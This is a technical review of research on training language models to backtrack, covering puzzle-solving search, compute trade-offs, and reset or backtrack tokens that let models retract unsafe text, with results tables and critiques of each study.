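The wrong action uses 39 a second time. The example stops at the backtrack token, so it does not include the correction. The model learns the right next step from the full solution, which is a separate training example.

For a puzzle x with full solution y, partial solution s and wrong action e, the loss is

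L = −log p(y | x) − log p(s | x) − log p(backtrack | x, s, e)

averaged over the examples. There is no term for the probability of e, so this is loss masking on the error.

All the errors are injected. One in five is a move that does not belong to the correct solution, as in depth-first search. The rest are split equally between miscalculations and broken rules.

When the trained model solves a puzzle, a search program runs around it:

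1. The model samples N continuations.
2. The program keeps those without a backtrack token as candidate answers.
3. Of those with the token, it picks about √N, deletes the last step of each and has the model continue from there. It can repeat this up to b times.
4. It returns the candidate with the lowest perplexity, which is the one whose tokens the model found most probable on average.

The program never checks whether a candidate reaches the target. It relies on the model's backtrack tokens and probabilities.

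### Where the Countdown gain comes from

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They tested the models on 5,000 problems that combined targets seen in training with new sets of numbers. The table gives the accuracies from the AAAI version. Results were similar on another 5,000 problems with new targets.

| Training data | How the model answers | 1B | 3B |
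|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | Greedy decoding | 28.6% | 34.0% |
| Correct solutions | Beam search, 16 partial solutions | 31.7% | 35.8% |
| With backtracking examples | Greedy decoding | 28.9% | 31.1% |
| With backtracking examples | Beam search, 16 partial solutions | 36.1% | 39.2% |
| With backtracking examples | Search program, N = 32, no returns | 70.7% | 67.0% |
| With backtracking examples | Search program, N = 32, one return | 73.5% | 68.8% |

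The reported gain of over 40 points is the difference between the first and last rows for the smaller model. Most of it comes from sampling and selection, not from returning to an earlier step. Training on backtracking examples added 0.3 points under greedy decoding, sampling and selection then added 41.7, and returning once added 2.9.

The model still contributes to the middle part, because its backtrack tokens remove bad candidates. Yang and colleagues conclude that the token can replace a separate reward model, which scores answers. Their evidence is that picking the best of 8 answers with a reward model gave only 41.3%, and picking from 32 gave 25.6%. But they did not run the natural control of sampling 32 answers from the model trained on correct solutions and choosing by perplexity. Without it, we cannot separate the effect of the token from that of sampling more answers.

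A plain depth-first search program with no language model solved 60.0% of the problems when it was allowed 64 returns.

In mazes, the training itself mattered much more. On 30 × 30 grids, a model trained on correct paths found 50.8% of the solutions with greedy decoding, and one trained with backtracking examples found 83.0%. The search program with N = 8 raised this to 91.8% without returns and 91.9% with one return. The backtracking examples may have improved the model's first choices, partly because they repeat the beginnings of correct paths.

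Yang and colleagues also used the search to improve the model. They ran it on the training problems, kept the answers an evaluator marked correct, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated this three times. The smaller model then solved 79.6% of the Countdown problems with greedy decoding, averaged over both test sets, using 34 tokens per answer. The search program had reached 72.8% with N = 16, using the equivalent of 355 tokens.

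The improved model needs no search program when it answers, but its training depends on an outside check. Its short answers suggest that it learned to solve the puzzle directly rather than to correct itself. Yang and colleagues did not apply the same procedure to the model trained on correct solutions, so it is unclear how much the backtracking examples contributed.

### Deleting a failed branch or keeping it

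Allowing more than one return brought little further gain. Yang and colleagues found that the model's continuations became much less varied after the second return; deletion itself makes such repetition likely.

If the model chooses a certain wrong step with probability q from a given prefix, deleting that step restores the same prefix, so the model will choose it again with probability q. If q is 0.9, three new attempts will all repeat the mistake 0.9³ = 73% of the time. Greedy decoding repeats it every time. A depth-first search program avoids this by recording which moves it has tried, but deleting the failed branch removes that record from the model's context.

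In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model that solved tasks by calling software tools. The model used greedy decoding and had up to six steps for each of 24 tasks.

| What stays in the context after a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The call and its error message | 31% | 42% |
| Nothing | 80% | 33% |
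| A short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| The call and its error message, with exact repeats blocked | 8% | 42% |

Keeping the failed call also encourages repetition, because models tend to copy text from their context. In a separate test with six small models, a failed call became more probable after it appeared in the context, even with an error message. Gumaan concludes that the context should change after a failure, but not by adding the failed action. Fewer repeats did not lead to more solved tasks, although with 24 tasks, 33% and 42% differ by only two tasks.

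Larger models that sample their answers can benefit from having failed branches deleted. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, took wrong solutions to competition math problems and had another model mark the branches that the solver had abandoned. They cut each solution off after a failed branch and sampled eight continuations with the branch kept, deleted or replaced by a summary. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

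| Model | Failed branch | Kept | Deleted | Summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Summarizing a failed branch always helped less than deleting it. The experiment probably overstates the harm of an average failed branch, since all the branches came from solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Still, repeating a mistake seems to have been a smaller danger here than being misled by it.

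A simple model explains why the two studies differ. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) compares K attempts from a clean context with K attempts that keep earlier failures. If an attempt succeeds with probability p₀ from a clean context and p₁ after a failure, the chances of at least one success are

clean: 1 − (1 − p₀)ᴷ

kept: 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

Its estimates for software tasks are p₀ = 0.761 and p₁ = 0.113. With these values, at least one of three attempts succeeds 98.6% of the time if each starts from a clean context, and 81.2% of the time if failed attempts stay in the context. But the 98.6% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. If greedy decoding made every clean attempt identical, the chance of success would stay at 76.1%, and keeping the failures would be better.

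### Pyligent and the trace of a failure

*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) describes Pyligent, a system that deletes a failed branch but leaves a short record of it. The model writes one numbered step at a time. It can add a step, give a final answer, or name an earlier step to return to and the reason.

Suppose step 1 of a Sudoku solution is correct, step 2 places a wrong digit, and the contradiction appears only at step 4. The model should then return to step 1, because returning to step 3 would leave the wrong digit in place. In Self-Backtracking, by contrast, the program goes back one step at a time.

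Training starts with correct solutions. The model continues from a point within each one, at first near the end and later closer to the start, while an exact checker tests each new step. When a branch fails, the checker gives the reason, and the program finds the step where the branch left the valid path. From these examples, the model learns to read the whole failed branch and write which step to return to and why. The failed branches are therefore on-policy errors with automatic labels, unlike the injected errors in Self-Backtracking.

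When the trained model outputs a request to return to an earlier step, the program deletes everything after that step and inserts a trace. The trace contains the reason for the failure, the first abandoned step and the step where the error appeared. The model also trains on examples that continue correctly after a trace.

The trace quotes the failed steps, and Gumaan's results suggest this could encourage a model to repeat them. But Pyligent trains the model to use the trace, and on Sudoku, training with traces gave clearly better results than training without them.

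### Results on graphs, Sudoku and Blocksworld

Beresnev and colleagues used three kinds of task: hidden graphs, 4 × 4 Sudoku and Blocksworld. In a hidden graph, the model must find a path to a goal but sees only the moves available from its current position. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters solved the graphs, and one with 4 billion solved the Sudoku and Blocksworld tasks.

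| Task | Correct solutions only | Pyligent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 48% | 66% |
| Sudoku with written explanations, mixed difficulty | 31% | 58% |
| Sudoku with written explanations, hardest puzzles | 20% | 34% |
| Blocksworld | 29.4% | 50.4% |

(The abstract gives the Blocksworld gain as 13 points, but the detailed results show 21.)

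A backtrack counts as perfect if it returns to the last correct step before the mistake. On the hidden graph, 47.7% of Pyligent's backtracks were perfect. The model trained on correct solutions seldom backtracked there, and 23.2% of its backtracks were perfect. In Blocksworld, only 14.4% of Pyligent's backtracks were perfect. More training on failed branches improved the quality of backtracks in Sudoku but usually lowered the share of puzzles Pyligent solved.

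The hidden graph task provides the strongest evidence that the model learned to recover. Solutions averaged about two backtracks, and the model trained on correct solutions rarely succeeded even though it could use the same backtrack action. However, the surrounding program showed the model when it had reached a dead end, so the model mainly had to decide where to return. A simple depth-first search program with a list of visited positions would solve every such graph, given enough moves.

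Most of the Blocksworld gain did not come from backtracking. Pyligent solved 25.2% of all tasks where the other model failed, and backtracking played a part in just over 11% of those successes, or about 3% of all tasks. It mattered more on long problems, contributing to roughly half of the successes at 28 actions, though there were few at that length.

Pyligent's training also included new correct steps that the model found while exploring, which could have improved its first choices. The reported ablations vary the traces and the amount of training on failed branches, but none removes the failed branches while keeping the newly found correct steps. So for Sudoku too, it is unclear how much the model gained from learning to recover.

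Beresnev and colleagues also trained a fresh copy of the model on all the data that Pyligent had collected. The fresh copy solved 69% of the mixed Sudoku puzzles, compared with 82% for the model that had alternated between exploring and training. Distribution mismatch may explain this, since the fresh copy learned from another model's errors, but the training schedules also differed. With a different exploration method, the fresh copy solved 74% of the mixed puzzles and the other model 81%, and the gap disappeared on the hardest puzzles.

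### A weak result without a search program

In *Project Aletheia*, Dixit, Liang and Telang (2026) tried to teach backtracking without a program that deletes text or restores an earlier state. They used Boolean satisfiability problems, in which a solver must set each variable to true or false so that every constraint holds.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote solutions that included wrong assignments, a conflict marker and a revision. A checker confirmed the final assignment in 496 of 500 solutions but did not verify the earlier steps. Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these solutions with LoRA for one pass, without masking the errors. They also trained a control on the same solutions with the conflicts and revisions removed.

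On 40 new problems, the model backtracked in two outputs (5%) and the control in none. If the two models were equally likely to backtrack, both of those outputs would still come from the first model about 25% of the time. The control was also almost certain to score zero, because an output counted only if it contained the conflict marker, which was absent from the control's training data.

Dixit and colleagues do not report whether backtracking made the answers more accurate. In the example they print, the model sets a variable to false because constraint 1 requires it, finds that constraint 2 fails, and changes the variable to true, which breaks constraint 1.

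## How much backtracking to teach, and what it costs

Most of Self-Backtracking's gain on Countdown came from sampling many continuations, and only a little from returning to an earlier step. Backtracking also uses tokens on steps the model later abandons, and the model could instead use those tokens to generate another independent attempt.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a system can spend 4,000 tokens on a problem and a direct solution takes 500. It can then sample eight solutions. If each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is

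1 − (1 − p)⁸

With p = 0.2, this is 83%, so using all 4,000 tokens on one output with backtracking is worthwhile only if that output is right more than 83% of the time.

This calculation favors independent attempts because it assumes that something can pick out the right solution and that every problem is equally hard. If the model solves half of the problems 40% of the time and the other half never, a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time on average, but eight attempts solve only 49% of the problems.

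Backtracking lets the model keep the correct steps it wrote before an error. Suppose each step is right 90% of the time and the model notices every error at once. It then writes about 50 ÷ 0.9 = 56 steps to complete a 50-step solution. Without backtracking, only 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.5% of attempts contain no error, so one success takes about 194 attempts on average. In a three-step solution, 73% of direct attempts succeed, so backtracking saves little work.

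Long outputs also cost more per token, because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, estimate the computation for an output of T tokens as

L × (aT + dT(T + 1)/2)

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the model and a the fixed cost per token in each layer. For their model with 17 million parameters, one output of 4,096 tokens costs about 39% more than eight outputs of 512 tokens. The eight can also run at the same time, while a single long output keeps the user waiting.

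### Countdown and Sudoku at equal compute

Qin and colleagues used this formula to compare the two approaches. They trained small models from scratch, some on written-out depth-first searches and others on the same solutions with the dead ends removed. The backtracking models wrote one output of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct models sampled several solutions to each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any sample was right.

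The direct model did better than the backtracking model at every budget on Countdown with four numbers, but the backtracking model did better on hard 9 × 9 Sudoku boards with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

One reason they give is that the backtracking model learned the search program's weaknesses. The program solved only 57% of the Countdown puzzles in the training data, and the model tended to make many mistakes on the puzzles where the program did. The direct model found most of its solutions within ten attempts. Increasing model size from 3 million to 144 million parameters improved the direct model but not the backtracking model, which was already close to the limit set by its training data. In Sudoku, the program solved 97% of the test boards, and both kinds of model improved with size.

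The written searches were also longer than necessary. When Qin and colleagues left out one intermediate step of the Countdown search, the backtracking model solved 124 of 200 test puzzles instead of 102, which brought it about level with the direct model. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies also improved the backtracking model, but not enough to beat the direct model.

They attribute the difference between the games mainly to depth. A Countdown solution has three moves, while a Sudoku board has 50 to 60 cells to fill. To test this, they chained two Countdown puzzles together, and the direct model's lead shrank or reversed. Starting Sudoku boards with ten more cells filled in narrowed the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters but had no clear effect at 17 million. These changes also altered the puzzles' difficulty, so they do not isolate the effect of depth, but the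 results fit the calculation above.

The direct model's win on Countdown depends on a perfect checker to choose among its attempts. When the researchers chose the answer by majority vote instead, the model did about as well as with a single attempt. Voting works poorly here partly because a puzzle can have several correct solutions, which split the vote. A checker is easy to write for Countdown, but not for most questions people ask a model.

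### What reinforcement learning changed

Qin and colleagues then applied GRPO to both Countdown models, using the same puzzles as before. The backtracking model improved from 51% to nearly 70% at full length, above the search program's 57%. It also no longer failed on the same puzzles as the program, which suggests it had found a better way to search.

RL raised the direct model's single-attempt success rate to just over 40%, but the model's solutions became so similar that further attempts added little. The model mostly learned to solve on the first attempt problems that it could already solve within 64 attempts.

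RL therefore made a single long output more useful and repeated sampling less useful. After RL, the backtracking model was only about as accurate as the direct model had been with repeated sampling before RL. For a system with a checker, teaching the model to backtrack and then applying RL brought no clear gain on this game. The Sudoku models were not trained with RL.

### Revision and sampling in larger models

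Larger models also tend to do better with independent attempts than with a chain of revised answers. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found this on competition mathematics and programming with Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 distillations and Gemini 2.5.

They tested three explanations. Choosing the best answer from the chain, instead of the last, did not close the gap. Context length did not explain it either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash was as accurate with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before the problem (63.2%) as without them (62.2%). The remaining explanation is that models explore less once they have seen an earlier answer. In later rounds, the models reasoned more briefly, and their answers were more alike than independent ones. Each round produced a complete answer, so the result bears only indirectly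 on corrections within one output.

Selecting among samples can lower accuracy. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, counted every model call, including calls for criticism and selection. Sampling two programs and keeping the one that passed more of the public examples raised accuracy by 6.2 points, averaged over five models. Sampling three and asking the same model to choose lowered it by 8.6 points, largely because the model often gave no usable answer when choosing. With the first available program kept in those cases, accuracy rose by 3.6 points instead. They also had two models criticize and revise their answers, which changed accuracy by +0.8 points in mathematics, −0.5 in programming and −7.2 in tasks that involved operating apps.

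They also give a simple condition for when revision pays. If p is the accuracy of first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and d the share of right answers it spoils, the gain is

(1 − p)r − pd

which is positive when p is below r/(r + d). Applied to the SCoRe results on MATH500, this gives a threshold of 24% for Gemini 1.5 Flash before training and 86% after it, if r and d stay fixed. The original model got 52.6% of its first answers right, so revision hurt it.

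### How many backtracks to demonstrate

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) controlled the number of dead ends in each demonstration, rather than including however many a depth-first search happened to meet. For Countdown and Sudoku, they used a program to insert a set number of wrong branches into a correct solution, each followed by a return to an earlier step. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on these demonstrations and then applied RL, with 90% of the reward for a correct answer and 10% for the right format.

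They also used Arc 1D, where the model has to work out the rule that turns one row of numbers into another.

| Task | Backtracks per demonstration | Accuracy after RL | Average output in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9% | 109 |
| Countdown | 1 | 69.7% | 796 |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4% | 4,703 |
| Sudoku | 1 | 0.0% | 7,028 |
| Sudoku | 5 | 28.9% | 7,691 |
| Sudoku | 10 | 0.0% | 7,608 |
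| Arc 1D | 0 | 90.8% | 270 |

Cai and colleagues found that the best number of backtracks in the demonstrations was one for Countdown, five for Sudoku and zero for Arc 1D, where accuracy fell as the number rose. They conclude that harder problems need more backtracks.

Three tasks are weak evidence for such a rule, especially as the original model could hardly do any of them. It solved 1.8% of the Arc 1D problems, 0.4% of the Countdown puzzles and no Sudoku boards. On Sudoku, one backtrack also did worse than none, so the results do not rise to a peak and then fall. Training broke down with one and with ten, which looks more like instability than a smooth effect of the number of backtracks, and five may have been the setting where training happened to work.

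Results without demonstrations help explain the results on the other two tasks. RL alone reached 47.9% on Countdown, so demonstrations with no backtracks made the model worse. They may have discouraged it from searching, leaving RL with fewer successful searches to strengthen. On Arc 1D, RL alone reached only 23.4%. The demonstrations there came from a program that applied hand-written rules, so they probably taught the model the rules, and wrong guesses added little.

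The Countdown gain also came with outputs about seven times as long. Seven answers of 109 tokens take about as much compute as one of 796, and a short program can check all seven. Cai and colleagues scored only one answer per problem, so their result does not conflict with the direct model winning at equal compute.

A later version of the paper reports a test of the method on competition mathematics with a model of 0.5 billion parameters. Accuracy after training was 25.7% with one backtrack per demonstration and 20.8% with none. Some of the gain may come from rewriting, because a much stronger model had rewritten the solutions to add the backtracks, while the solutions without backtracks were the originals.

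### Whether the demonstrations have to be correct

Cai and colleagues also tested whether wrong demonstrations do harm. On eight tasks, they fine-tuned one model on its own solutions with right answers and another on its own solutions with wrong ones, then applied RL to both. On all but one task, the two kinds of demonstration either both helped or both hurt. On Countdown, they repeated the test with long solutions written by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. Rewards during RL converged to similar levels whether those solutions ended in a right, wrong or unreadable answer, or none. Even solutions with wrong answers led to slightly better results than RL alone.

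The content of the demonstrations still mattered. When each problem was paired with the demonstration for a different problem, accuracy after RL was 0.0% on Countdown, Sudoku and Arc 1D.

A long Countdown solution with a wrong answer still contains many valid calculations, sensible backtracking and correctly rejected candidates. The test therefore shows that RL can tolerate wrong final answers, and the mismatched demonstrations show that RL cannot repair reasoning unrelated to the problem. The test does not show what happens when the corrections themselves are wrong, as when [BACK] followed valid steps in iGSM.

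### Bursts of backtracking in long reasoning

Reasoning models backtrack without being told how often to do so. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) examined 6,000 reasoning traces by Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, scored each line of every trace for how strongly that line reconsidered earlier work. The researchers counted lines above a chosen score as backtracks and grouped backtracks that began within 500 words of each other into clusters. They call a cluster of two or more backtracks a multi-burst.

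| Measure | 2024, right answer | 2024, wrong answer | 2025, right answer | 2025, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 5,752 | 14,898 | 6,385 | 14,627 |
| Average multi-bursts per trace | 1.90 | 4.78 | 2.26 | 4.52 |
| Backtracks as a share of lines in the last twentieth | 4–5% | 21–25% | 3% | 13–15% |

At moderate scores, at least 93% of successful traces also contained a backtrack, and the first typically came earlier than in wrong traces (after about 2,000 words instead of 3,000 on the 2024 problems). Successful traces could therefore include early, isolated repairs, while wrong traces kept returning to earlier work until late in the trace. Wrong traces also had more multi-bursts in 11 other combinations of model and dataset.

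Much of the difference in multi-bursts comes from length. On the 2024 problems, wrong traces had about 2.5 times as many multi-bursts but were also about 2.6 times as long. The difference near the end of the traces is more informative because it compares shares of lines rather than counts. But some of that difference may only reflect that successful traces end with the model settled on an answer and with little left to revise.

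Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi turned the pattern into a rule for stopping traces early. After a set number of words, a statistical model uses the backtracks so far to estimate how likely the trace is to fail, and the system abandons the trace if the estimate is too high. At 2,000 words, the rule also requires at least two backtracks to abandon a trace, so that one early repair is never enough. The table compares this rule with keeping only traces that finish within the same number of words. Each cell gives the 2024 result, then the 2025 result.

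| Checkpoint in words | Traces the rule abandons | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy with a length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 73.2% / 64.5% | 73.2% / 64.5% |
| 2,000 | 21.7% / 27.0% | 73.5% / 64.5% | 10.0% / 6.7% |
| 5,000 | 64.6% / 49.1% | 68.2% / 60.2% | 45.7% / 35.9% |
| 8,000 | 42.7% / 45.2% | 73.9% / 64.1% | 71.9% / 54.4% |
| 12,000 | 26.8% / 35.0% | 79.4% / 69.3% | 80.6% / 71.7% |

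The rule compares well with the early length limits, but much less well with the first row. At 2,000 words, it abandons about a quarter of the traces without making the rest noticeably more accurate, and at 5,000 words accuracy falls. At 12,000 words, the plain length limit does better than the rule.

The very low scores for the early limits probably depend on counting a problem as wrong if no trace for it survives. The scores of 10.0% and 6.7% suggest this method because they equal exactly three and two of the 30 problems in a year. A simpler rule based only on the rate of backtracks did at least as well as the full rule at 5,000 and 8,000 words, so clustering added little. The researchers tested the rule only on finished traces, not in a running system.

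### Why bursts may not cause the failures

Hard problems lead to more wrong answers and also give a model more reason to revise, so comparing right and wrong traces across 60 problems mixes the effect of difficulty with any effect of revision. Even on a single problem, a model that goes wrong early may keep revising because nothing works. In that case the early mistake causes the revisions, and forcing the model to stop would save tokens without producing a right answer.

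Feng and colleagues controlled for problem difficulty by comparing traces for the same problem. In most of the ten models they studied, shorter traces with less reviewing were still more often correct. The share of steps in abandoned branches predicted failure best. Choosing the trace with the smallest such share from a set of 64 raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by about 5 to 13 percentage points.

They call this choice a causal test, but choosing among finished traces does not change how a model reasons, so it only confirms that the measure predicts success. Their experiment with deleted branches was an actual intervention, and it shows that abandoned text can do harm while it stays in the context. It does not show that the model should have backtracked less, since without backtracking the model would have continued down the failed branch.

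A backtrack is justified if the branch the model abandons can no longer lead to a solution. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, tracked this in Qwen3-8B's reasoning on logic, arithmetic and planning puzzles, where a program can check each branch. Of the steps flagged as premature changes of direction based on words such as "alternatively", about half actually left a branch that could not lead to a solution. Penalizing such words in training would therefore discourage justified backtracking about as often as premature backtracking.

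Li and colleagues compared traces of the same length on the same task. Deriving a result again was associated with almost no change in the odds of a wrong answer (odds ratio 0.98). Unnecessarily rechecking a result was associated with lower odds (0.37), and taking a step that did not follow from earlier results with nearly triple the odds (2.90). These are correlations, but they suggest that unsupported steps are a likelier source of wrong answers than repeated checking.

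## Reset and backtrack tokens for unsafe text

A model deciding whether to abandon a line of reasoning has to judge whether that line could still lead to a solution. Harmful text is often easier to judge, because a threat or an insult is usually recognizable from the words alone. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) proposed that it might also be easier for a model to recognize unsafe text after writing some of it than to avoid starting it.

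Zhang and colleagues trained models to write a special token, [RESET], when a reply becomes unsafe, and then to answer again from the beginning. The serving software removes everything up to and including [RESET] before it returns the reply, but that text stays in the model's context, so the model can still read its first attempt while writing the second. The researchers suggest that this helps the model write a safer reply, but they did not test a version that deletes the text from the context.

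### A loss that leaves out the unsafe text

Safety datasets often pair a request x with a safe reply y⁺ and an unsafe reply y⁻. Ordinary SFT uses only the safe reply. Zhang and colleagues also used the beginning of the unsafe one. They cut y⁻ at random points until a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the part before the cut to be unsafe. If u is that part, the loss for one example is

L = −log p([RESET] y⁺ | x, u) − log p(y⁺ | x)

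The first term trains the model to reset after the unsafe beginning and then write the safe reply. The second trains it to write the safe reply directly. The loss masks the unsafe text u, so the model isn't trained to produce it.

The researchers fine-tuned the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B because the chat versions had already been through safety training. They trained on 12,260 pairs of general replies and 1,367 pairs of safe and unsafe replies. In early experiments, an even mix of the two made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer.

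After SFT alone, the models rarely reset. On 1,033 test prompts, most of them harmful requests, Llama reset in 0.2% of its replies, or about two, while about 50 replies were unsafe. It reset 66.7% of the time when the researchers planted an opening to its reply that agreed to the request. As with injected errors in multiplication and Sudoku, the model responded to planted text much more often than to its own.

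### Preference pairs

The researchers then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a simpler alternative to RL with a separate reward model. For a preferred reply w and a rejected reply l, the loss is

L = −log σ(β [log(π(w | x) ÷ π₀(w | x)) − log(π(l | x) ÷ π₀(l | x))])

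where π is the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the copy. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Zhang and colleagues built two kinds of pair. In this illustration, a user asks for an insulting message about a colleague named Sam.

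| Purpose | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reward a needed reset | Here you go: everyone knows [RESET] I won't insult Sam, but I can help you raise the problem. | Here you go: everyone knows Sam is useless. |
| Discourage a needless reset | I won't insult Sam, but I can help you raise the problem. | I won't insult [RESET] Here you go: everyone knows Sam is useless. |

Both replies in a pair begin with the same words, so the probability of those words cancels out of the loss. In the first pair, DPO compares only "[RESET] I won't insult Sam…" with "Sam is useless", given the same unsafe beginning. DPO therefore doesn't directly train the model on the unsafe beginning either, even without a mask.

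The second kind of pair only weakly discourages needless resets. Its rejected reply resets and then turns unsafe, so training can lower the loss by making unsafe text less probable after [RESET], without making [RESET] itself less probable. Zhang and colleagues mention, but did not try, another pair in which a needless reset leads from one safe reply to another.

### Fewer unsafe replies, but many resets

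The next table compares the models with baselines that learned from the same data without resets. All the models used greedy decoding.

| Model | Training | Replies with a reset | Unsafe replies, baseline | Unsafe replies, reset model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | SFT | 0.2% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT and DPO | 49.9% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SFT | 2.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SFT and DPO | 60.6% | 10.8% | 6.1% |

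After DPO, Llama gave 15 unsafe replies, compared with 54 for the baseline. The abstract gives this as a fall from 6.1% to 1.5%, but in the table 6.1% is Gemma's result with resets. The version published at ICLR 2025 has the same discrepancy. The like-for-like fall is from 5.2% to 1.5%, a factor of about 3.5 rather than the abstract's four.

Llama Guard 2 selected the training pairs and the unsafe beginnings, and it also judged the test replies. If it misses some kind of harm, the training data would contain few examples of that harm and the test would not count it, so the true rates of unsafe replies could be higher.

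On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness scored out of 10, Llama scored 7.12 with resets and 6.68 without, while Gemma scored 4.96 with resets and 5.20 without. The reset models almost never reset outside the safety tests.

In those tests, Llama reset in half of its replies, although only about one in twenty baseline replies was unsafe. Zhang and colleagues conclude that some resets were false alarms. In one example, the model refused a request, reset, and refused again. Other resets may have been necessary, since the training did not discourage unsafe beginnings and the model may have started more replies unsafely than the baseline did.

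The safety gain was larger when the models sampled at a temperature of 1. The Llama baseline then gave unsafe replies 14.4% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the reset model. A single reply from the reset model was unsafe less often than the safer of two baseline replies. On Countdown, by contrast, independent attempts beat backtracking at equal compute.

The method did less well when Peng and colleagues applied it to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to compare it with RECAP. The model answered 84.4% of harmful requests safely, compared with 96.8% after ordinary RL. The difference may be because SFT and DPO are weaker training than RL, not because of the reset token.

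### Waiting time and the token's logit bias

A reset wastes the tokens before it and delays the first text that the user sees. On the safety prompts, users of the Llama model would have waited about one second longer on average, and throughput (useful tokens per second) fell by about 12%. On ordinary requests, throughput hardly changed because the model seldom reset.

Developers can make resets rarer without retraining by adding a negative number, called a logit bias, to the [RESET] token's score before computing the probabilities. With a bias of −5, greedy decoding picks [RESET] only if its probability before the bias is more than e⁵ ≈ 148 times that of the most probable alternative. This removed most of the slowdown and left safety at a similar level.

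A bias of −20 raises that threshold to about 485 million. This roughly doubled the rate of unsafe replies, from 1.5% to about 3%, which is still below the baseline's 5.2%. If few resets passed that threshold, some of the safety gain must come from better first replies rather than from resetting.

### BSAFE: replacing one passage

A full restart is wasteful when a long and useful reply contains a single offensive sentence. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, trained models to go back to a chosen point and replace only the harmful passage. After such a passage, the model does the following:

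1. It writes a backtrack token.
2. It repeats the harmful passage word for word, which marks what to replace.
3. It writes a replace token and a safe version of the passage.
4. It continues with the rest of the reply.

The loss excludes the harmful passage where it first appears but includes the copy after the backtrack token. The model therefore gets some training in writing harmful text, but only in copying text already in its context.

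Each type of violation, such as toxicity or bias, can have its own pair of tokens, so a developer can set a separate logit bias for each type. A medical researcher, for example, could switch off a rule against giving medical information and leave the others on.

Gemma 2 27B generated the training data, which consisted of 128,000 question-answer pairs in which the answer turns harmful, along with safe replacements. Sel and colleagues tested the models on 100 replies that started helpfully and then contained the beginning of a harmful passage. Gemini 2.0 judged the continuations. Gemma 2 9B gave harmful continuations in 52% of cases after ordinary instruction tuning, 45% after training to reset, and 9% with BSAFE. Its scores on two mathematics benchmarks hardly changed.

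The comparison with resetting is weak evidence about the method of Zhang and colleagues, because the reset model instead followed a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, which trained models to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning. BSAFE also had an advantage because its training examples closely resembled the test. All the harmful passages in the test were planted, so the result does not show how often BSAFE would catch harmful text that a model wrote itself.

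### Naming the violation and the number of tokens to remove

In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) addressed that last problem by training models on their own violations. They also replaced the repeated passage with two tokens, one for the type of violation and one for the number of tokens to remove. The table shows an invented example in which each word and the final period count as one token.

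| Part of the output | Text | Does the user see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Useful text | Hold the button for ten seconds. | Yes |
| Violation | Only an idiot would forget this. | No |
| Recognition | Type: toxicity | No |
| Instruction to the software | Remove 7 tokens | No |
| Continuation | Then wait for the green light. | Yes |

As with [RESET], the software removes the violation from the reply but not from the model's context. The shorter format used an average of 72.6 fewer tokens per corrected reply than BSAFE.

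Training begins with SFT on injected violations. The original BSAFE data had made replies worse: in a comparison judged by Gemini 2.0, a model trained with that approach won only 28.2% of the time against an ordinary instruction-tuned model. For the new data, the model to be trained first wrote good replies, and the researchers then inserted a violation into each at a place where it fit the context. The correct number of tokens and the safe continuation were therefore already known. With this data, the model won 49.4% of comparisons. (The formula in the paper leaves the violation out of the model's input. This is presumably a slip, since the model would otherwise learn to backtrack after safe text.)

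In the second stage, the model writes its own replies and learns through GRPO. Another language model acts as a critic, finding violations and checking whether each backtrack was necessary. The reward depends on the whole reply:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe reply without backtracking | +1 |
| Wrote a violation and corrected it well | +1 |
| Wrote a violation and corrected it badly | −0.2 |
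| Backtracked from safe text | −0.5 |
| Wrote a violation and did not backtrack | −1 |

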